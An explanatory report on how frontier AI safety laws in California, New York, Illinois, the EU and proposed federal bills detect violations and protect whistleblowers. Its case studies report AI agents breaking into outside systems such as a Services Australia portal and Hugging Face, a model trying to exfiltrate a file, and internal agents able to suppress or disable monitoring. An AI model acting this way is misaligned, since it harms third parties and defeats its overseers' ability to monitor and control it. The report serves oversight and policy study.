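# Whistleblower channels and investigation triggers for safety violations by frontier AI developers

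## The rules AI developers can break and the bodies that enforce them

A whistleblower channel is a procedure for someone inside an organisation to report wrongdoing or danger, to the organisation itself or to a public authority. An investigation trigger is the condition that obliges or allows an authority to look into such a report. California, the European Union and a few other jurisdictions now regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. These laws rely heavily on what the developers disclose about themselves, so a breach may come to light only because an employee reports it. Lawmakers have to decide how quickly the authority must act, and whether its deadline should run from the first report or from some later event. Both decisions depend first on what counts as a breach.

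### One skipped test

Suppose an engineer works on safety testing at a large AI company in California. The company has published a safety framework, which describes how it manages the worst risks from its models. In it, the company promises to test before every release whether the new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Three weeks after a release, the engineer looks for the test results and finds none. A message in the project's chat shows that a manager, short of time, decided to reuse the previous model's scores. The new model has hurt nobody, and it might have passed the test.

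Before she went looking, she may have felt for months that the company rushed its releases. She may have been right, but she couldn't yet name a specific act or a rule it might have broken.

The framework might instead promise the biological test only for models above a certain size, with this model just below that threshold. Releasing it untested might still be reckless, but it would probably be lawful under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, prescribes no particular test. It does protect certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no rule.

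An incident is different again, because it is something that happens, whoever is at fault. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
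- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harm to anyone or anything. A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A company can follow every rule and still have a critical safety incident, for instance if thieves defeat good security, but it breaks the law if it does not report the incident to the state, normally within 15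 days.

The engineer discovered a violation rather than an incident, since nothing has happened. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, and this company did not. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. If the company's summary presented the old scores as new ones, that statement is a second violation, unless whoever made it acted reasonably and in good faith. This exception does not excuse the missing test.

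### Four laws, four enforcers

SB 53 was the first of three state laws with much the same structure. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The European Union has its own law, the AI Act, whose strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Start |
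|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, who alone can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
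| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploy it in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
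| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, on thresholds close to California's | Much as in California, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | The Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services has oversight | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same computing and revenue thresholds as California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit and a disclosure statement on file with the state | The Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency receives incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

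The "operations" are the arithmetic steps that a computer performs in training a model. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a developer can have duties under EU law but none under California law. The EU's Code of Practice is a detailed set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the Code covers harmful manipulation in addition to the dangers that California covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission in other ways that it complies.

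The EU's AI Act itself requires developers of these models to evaluate them. The Commission could therefore ask whether a company that skipped the test had tested adequately, regardless of what its framework promised, whereas a Californian court would start with that promise.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty under the act for violating these requirements.

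The penalties are small for large companies, at least in the United States. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that paid the full Californian penalty for one violation would lose 0.01% of that revenue. Article 101 of the AI Act would allow the Commission to fine a company with a €10 billion turnover up to €300 million. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation but does not explain how to count violations, which could greatly change the total. If the Californian developer skipped the same test for four models, a court might count four violations or treat them as a single bad policy. The developer would probably fear the publicity of a lawsuit, and the internal documents it brings out, more than the penalty.

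In Illinois, developers' duty to write and comply with a framework begins in 2028, a year after the act's other requirements, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer that skips a promised test in 2027 will therefore not have broken the Illinois framework rule, though it may have broken California's.

In California, only the Attorney General can sue to penalise a developer for violating SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but it cannot sue. Competitors, customers and engineers who report violations cannot seek the penalty either, though an engineer can sue over how the company treats her after she reports. SB 53 sets no threshold at which the Attorney General must investigate.

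### When a company's own promises bind it

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before release, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. The developer chooses its own approach to each subject, but it must describe that approach in the framework and then follow it. The commitments in a framework are therefore legally binding, as Kodama and Chen write in their guide.

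Two companies can release equally dangerous models after equally thin testing, and only the one that promised more will have broken the law. A promise to "run the biological test on the final version of every model" is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a promise to "test as appropriate." The act therefore gives developers some reason to write loosely. A large developer must still publish a framework that covers all ten subjects, and an evasive one invites the complaint that it fails to describe anything, but developers can be quite imprecise without being evasive.

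A developer may also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Whether the engineer's company broke the law therefore depends on which version applied on the day of release. If the managers had formally dropped the biological test a week earlier, they could argue that they followed the framework in force at release. For up to a month, nobody outside the company could tell a lawful change from a breach of the framework. A regulator would want dated drafts and approval records before believing either the engineer or the managers.

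The public thus cannot see most of the proof of a violation. The framework and the summary of risk assessments that accompanies a new model are public, but in the engineer's case both could look normal, because a summary based on reused scores reads the same as one based on new scores. The proof is in an empty results folder and a manager's chat message. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves some evidence, but SB 53 applies that duty to the published documents and not to test logs or internal messages.

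Illinois has gone furthest towards opening these records to outsiders. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with its framework, which Morrison Foerster note neither California nor New York requires. An auditor who asked for the biological results would probably notice that they were missing. But a yearly audit could come many months after the release, while an employee who was there can report the gap the same day. The Attorney General also receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

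### Federal law

No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties, and the federal government has so far mainly tried to restrain the states. After the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge such laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and the FRONTIER Act would do so. The bill, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, has six sponsors, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Section 9 would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's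 office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. That version of the bill may already be out of date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) likewise reports that under her 19 November summary, more protective state laws would stand. The bill lapses if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

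The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's computing threshold and its rule that a large developer must comply with its own framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would leave less room for vague promises. The penalty is again $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If a court treated the skipped test in the engineer's case as a continuing violation, 30 days without it could cost $30 million. The federal Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the incident reports. The bill also treats the theft of model weights, or the loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt.

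Until Congress passes such a law, the state laws apply as written. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. Illinois will do the same only if the federal rules include independent audits.

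## How regulators find out about alleged violations

California's Attorney General might learn about the empty results folder from the company, from an outsider who notices a discrepancy, or from the engineer who found it. These routes differ in what they can reveal and in who decides when the Attorney General hears of it.

| Route | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who controls the timing |
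|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident reports | Events that no outsider noticed | Breaches without an incident; anything the developer has not found | The developer, up to a legal deadline |
| Periodic filings and audits | Gaps between a framework and the company's records | Events since the last review; whatever the developer leaves out | The law, or a schedule the developer proposes |
| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Models and records they have no access to | Mostly the developer, which grants access |
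| The public and competitors | Contradictions between published documents; behaviour of released models | Internal tests and unreleased models | The complainant, once the material is public |
| Victims | Harm and how it came about | Breaches that hurt nobody; intrusions nobody notices | The victim, after the harm |
| The press | Leaked documents, and links between scattered facts | Whatever its sources do not know or will not share | The outlet and its sources |
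| Insiders | Skipped tests, ignored warnings, plans before a release | What nobody in the company has noticed | The insider |

### What developers disclose about themselves

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports may tell a regulator about events it would never have heard of otherwise. But the act does not require a company to report that it has broken its own framework, for instance by skipping a test. The 15-day period also does not start if the evidence of an incident is in a log that nobody has read.

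Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. These summaries, which developers write themselves, are the state's only regular source of information about models that a company never releases. The yearly audits in Illinois, once they begin, will be more thorough.

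Outside evaluators are companies or research groups that test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator examining the engineer's model might well discover that it could help someone make a biological weapon, but not necessarily that the company had skipped its own test, because evaluators don't see the project's chat. The developer usually decides which version of the model they see and for how long. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI commissioned and published an independent report afterward, but by then the attack was public.

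### The Medicare portal

A case from Australia shows how much can depend on the developer discovering an incident itself. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It got into the non-public part of a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says that the model did not access individual patient records.

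The intrusion happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, also shows delays within the government. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

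The government received the email 83 days after the intrusion. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its model had done, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the agency. If an employee had told the Australian authorities on 12 August, they could have found out 29 days sooner, but a whistleblower probably could not have shortened the period before OpenAI noticed.

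Services Australia, the victim, had not noticed the breach either. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, he said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). He added that three other government health-related websites might have been affected. OpenAI later described activity of varying seriousness at three further Australian sites; the material the agents downloaded from one of them seems to have been public already.

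OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* quotes him as saying that the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". This describes the problem fairly, since OpenAI chose the date, recipient and wording of its notification.

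According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Further investigation may explain the difference, but an official who read only the email would have had reason to treat the case as less urgent than it was.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would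 have reported any within days. Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and OpenAI's review had covered billions of runs, but Parliament had no independent way to check either review.

A duty like California's would probably not have required the developer to report the intrusion, because it injured nobody and the model got around the Australian government's controls rather than deceiving its own developer. The July draft of the federal FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly and would come closer to requiring a report.

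### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Outsiders can identify alleged violations more easily when the evidence is already public. In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, states that there was no definitive evidence that the model reached this level.

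Within days, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking this framework and therefore SB 53. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides of the dispute.

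OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability, so the company had broken no rule. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report.

The parties therefore disagree about both the text and the facts. The text is public, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found it unambiguous. A court could reach its own view by reading the same few pages. It might also ask whether OpenAI's note in the safety report explained the rule or changed it. If the note changed the rule, OpenAI would have to show that it had properly amended its framework by the time of the release.

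The facts are harder for an outsider to judge. OpenAI relied on indirect tests of autonomy and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a regulator cannot learn from it how GPT-5.3-Codex scored or whether any of the experts objected.

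The Midas Project made the accusation in public, and Nolan's article mentions no formal filing with the state. A representative of the Attorney General's office told her it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since, so it is unclear whether the accusation led to an investigation.

In September the group published a broader analysis accusing OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during 2026. OpenAI had issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new legal requirements (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The company promised in it to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each. The safety reports for the next three releases (the GPT-5.6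 preview, the final GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) did not include these tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that the framework explains how its existing practices align with regulatory requirements.

A reader could find this gap by comparing two documents, so no employee had to take a risk to reveal it. But that reader can establish only that OpenAI did not publish the tiers. The company may have assigned them internally or never made the assessment, and which of these happened could determine whether it broke its promise.

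### Competitors, victims and the press

Competitors have the skill to test one another's released models and a commercial reason to publicise what they find. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A regulator would want to repeat such a test before relying on a rival's word, and could do so with access to the same model. Competitors also have a reason to keep quiet about failings they share, such as agents breaking into outside systems, which several large developers disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had done.

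Victims know that something has happened to them, but often not why. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits in California courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on behalf of teenagers and adults who they said had been harmed by chatbots. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes their claim that OpenAI released the model GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings" that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The families could describe the conversations and the deaths themselves, but they would need internal records or testimony to prove what OpenAI's managers had known.

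State governments are in much the same position when they sue. Florida sued OpenAI, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, presents the suit as the first such case by a state. In the complaint, the office claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff has reason to believe but cannot vouch for. A lawsuit can eventually force a company to hand over documents, but this takes time and can happen only after harm has occurred.

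Journalists sometimes obtain documents before they are officially published. ABC News in Australia obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia before parliament published the government's correspondence. Reporters can also get answers from companies, and much of what is public about OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex comes from its replies to the reporter Nolan. But journalists investigate what their readers will care about, and they may not pursue a missing test result that has no victim unless somebody gives them an unusually good document. That person is often an insider, so it is hard to count the press as a route separate from insider disclosures.

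### Investigations that begin without a known report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. A senior official confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, after the New York Post broke the story, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and could issue formal demands for information. The FTC can pursue such allegations without showing that anyone broke an AI law.

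It is unclear what prompted the FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began in the summer. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If both are right, the investigation started in June or the first three weeks of July, and the attack, the best-known incident of the year, did not cause it. An FTC spokesperson declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). An insider's report, a consumer complaint or Ferguson's own initiative could have prompted it. The agency also expects to examine METR, a research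 group that evaluates AI models, so it may want to know what outside evaluators have seen.

California's largest case so far followed a disclosure by OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that it created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Press accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier developers. Bonta seems to have found older, broader laws more useful, perhaps because they don't depend on what a company promised in its framework.

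California's complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted correspondence, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state and had published detailed reports on the attack. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. If California's description is accurate, the state still knew little more than was public four months after the attack, even though it had formal powers and a famous incident to ask about. An employee could have told the state which records existed and what to call them in the subpoena. In Europe, the AI Office can also request information from developers, but it likewise needs to know what to request.

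### How corporate fraud comes to light

AI regulation is too new for there to be statistics on how regulators find out about alleged violations. The best comparison is probably corporate fraud, where researchers have counted how many cases each type of source exposed.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They took most of their cases from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and traced who had first brought each fraud to light. No single group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets, 7%.

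Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The sample is small and health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but insiders' willingness to come forward evidently can change.

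*Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey of its members, covers 1,921 cases they investigated, from 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 14%. About half of the tips (52%) came from employees, and the rest came from customers, suppliers and others. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 22% of the cases, not the 43% often quoted to show the value of whistleblowers. The 22% is fairly close to the 17% that Dyck, Morse and Zingales found with a quite different method.

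Neither figure applies directly to AI. Occupational fraud is committed against an employer, who therefore wants to catch the culprit, whereas a developer that skips a test might prefer that nobody found out. Both datasets also exclude undetected frauds, in which insiders may be more or less important. Large companies also have investors who read their audited accounts and short sellers who profit from exposing lies, but no comparable group has a financial incentive to scrutinise a frontier developer's safety tests. This last difference in particular suggests that employees account for a larger share of discoveries in AI than in finance, though this is a guess.

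### Are insiders indispensable?

The case for relying on insiders is strongest for models that a company uses only internally, such as the Medicare model. These models have no customers to complain about them, competitors can't test them, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish a report on them. The state receives the developer's periodic summaries, but otherwise depends on incident reports, staff, or victims who happen to notice an intrusion.

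Insiders also matter when a case depends on what managers knew. Because of SB 53's good-faith exception, the Attorney General may have to prove that whoever presented the old biological scores as new ones knew they were old. The manager's chat message could settle that. Investigators could also, in principle, obtain the message by subpoena, but they would first need some reason to suspect that it existed.

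The argument is much weaker when published documents show that a promise was broken. The Midas Project noticed that OpenAI's safety reports lacked risk tiers without needing a source inside the company. A regulator that employed two or three people to compare every framework with every safety report would probably catch most such gaps, at little cost and without putting anyone's career at risk.

Insiders also miss some failures. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare intrusion for weeks, although the company's own systems had recorded it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's own report in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Employees cannot report alerts they never receive, so for such failures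 a regulator would do better to require developers to keep and search their logs than to wait for someone to come forward.

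## Protected disclosure: who may report what, and to whom

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to fire or otherwise punish the person who made it. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about, who receives it, and what grounds the person has for believing it. It must meet all four conditions under the same law. An engineer with excellent evidence of a violation may still be unprotected if she takes it to a journalist.

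Five texts matter most for people who work at frontier developers. SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, which already contained section 1102.5, a general statute for employees in every industry. New York also has a general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law. The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

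| Law | Person | Subject | Recipient | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | An employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | A violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with authority over the problem | "Reasonable cause to believe" |
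| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | "A government or law enforcement agency", a manager, or an employee with authority over the problem | "Reasonable cause to believe" |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of "law, rule or regulation", or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | A supervisor, or a "public body", usually after an attempt to notify the employer | "Reasonably believes" |
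| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former staff | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The company's internal channel or a competent authority; the public in limited circumstances | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law related to AI, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority over the problem | "Reasonably believes" |

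### California's two layers

Under section 1102.5 (reproduced by FindLaw), any employee may report a suspected violation of a state statute such as SB 53, even if reporting violations is part of her job. SB 53 also provides that its new chapter does not limit the rights of employees outside the covered group to report violations. An accountant who learned that her company had skipped a promised safety test could therefore tell the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully punish her.

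SB 53 may help whistleblowers most by creating new violations of state law, which employees can report under a statute that already existed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report misleading statements about catastrophic risk, incidents that the company failed to report, and departures from its framework.

Covered employees can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months might not qualify either. A model that helps criminals carry out an enormous cyberattack under their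 own direction would not qualify, because the act covers only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report any violation of the act, whether or not it has caused harm, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk concerns foreseeable harm. Some critics have read the act more narrowly. A table in San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* lists reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". The confusion probably comes from the list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm. In the whistleblower chapter, that list helps define who counts as a covered employee but does not limit what the employee may report.

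SB 53 lists "a federal authority" among the permitted recipients of reports but does not define the term. The Institute for Law & AI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt whether it includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the act largely settles that it means California's, since it requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees.

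SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected disclosures, although companies must send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 still protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the office, because it is a government agency. That protection does not cover a safety researcher who warns the office of a danger that breaks no law. To be protected, the researcher would need to report the danger to the Attorney General instead.

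SB 53's chapter also binds only frontier developers, and an employee may not know whether her company has trained a model above the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. That list is probably longer now, but companies do not always publish how much computing power they used to train their models.

California's section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information, but SB 53's chapter contains no such exception. If a safety tester and the accountant both sent the Attorney General the same confidential test logs, the company could argue that the exception applied to the accountant, but not to the tester. It is uncertain how far a court would accept that argument, since a company could describe almost any internal safety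 document as a trade secret.

### New York and the European Union

New York's whistleblower statute protects an employee who "discloses, or threatens to disclose" a violation or a danger, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The Institute for Law & AI says that the statute also covers contractors and that a serious danger to one person can be enough. New York's legislators didn't write a new whistleblower regime for the RAISE Act, and the state will rely on this existing law, San Francisco Public Press reports.

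New York's statute requires someone who goes to a public body to have first made "a good faith effort" to notify the employer (*NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). California's laws have no such condition. New York waives the requirement in some circumstances, including an imminent and serious danger to the public or a reasonable fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence. If no exception applies, an engineer who emailed the state before speaking to her manager might lose her protection in New York but would keep it in California.

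The European Directive protects the widest range of people. It covers the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers a whistleblower's relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with SB 53, and points out that in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee because a family member reported a violation.

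The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law or of conduct that defeats the law's purpose, but not reports of danger alone. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that knows of a grave danger and does nothing has probably breached the act. A law that protects only reports of violations can therefore cover most serious dangers if developers' duties are broad. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information and keep their promises, so California needed a separate rule for dangers.

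The Directive operates through each member state's national law, which is a problem for staff outside Europe. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest that American insiders might report to the EU's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel, if no American authority has the necessary expertise. An engineer employed in San Francisco could write to the office, but she would probably struggle to enforce a European law against her American employer. Section 1102.5 might not help her either, because it covers violations of state and federal law, and a court could doubt that the California legislature meant "government agency" to include a European one.

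### The federal bill

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

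In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block by objecting. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), published on 5 November, describes the bill as still pending and does not report who, if anyone, objected. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

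The bill would apply nationwide to companies of any size that develop or use AI. Sayidali and colleagues think its main strength is that it covers dangers as well as violations, because many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws do not cover such risks.

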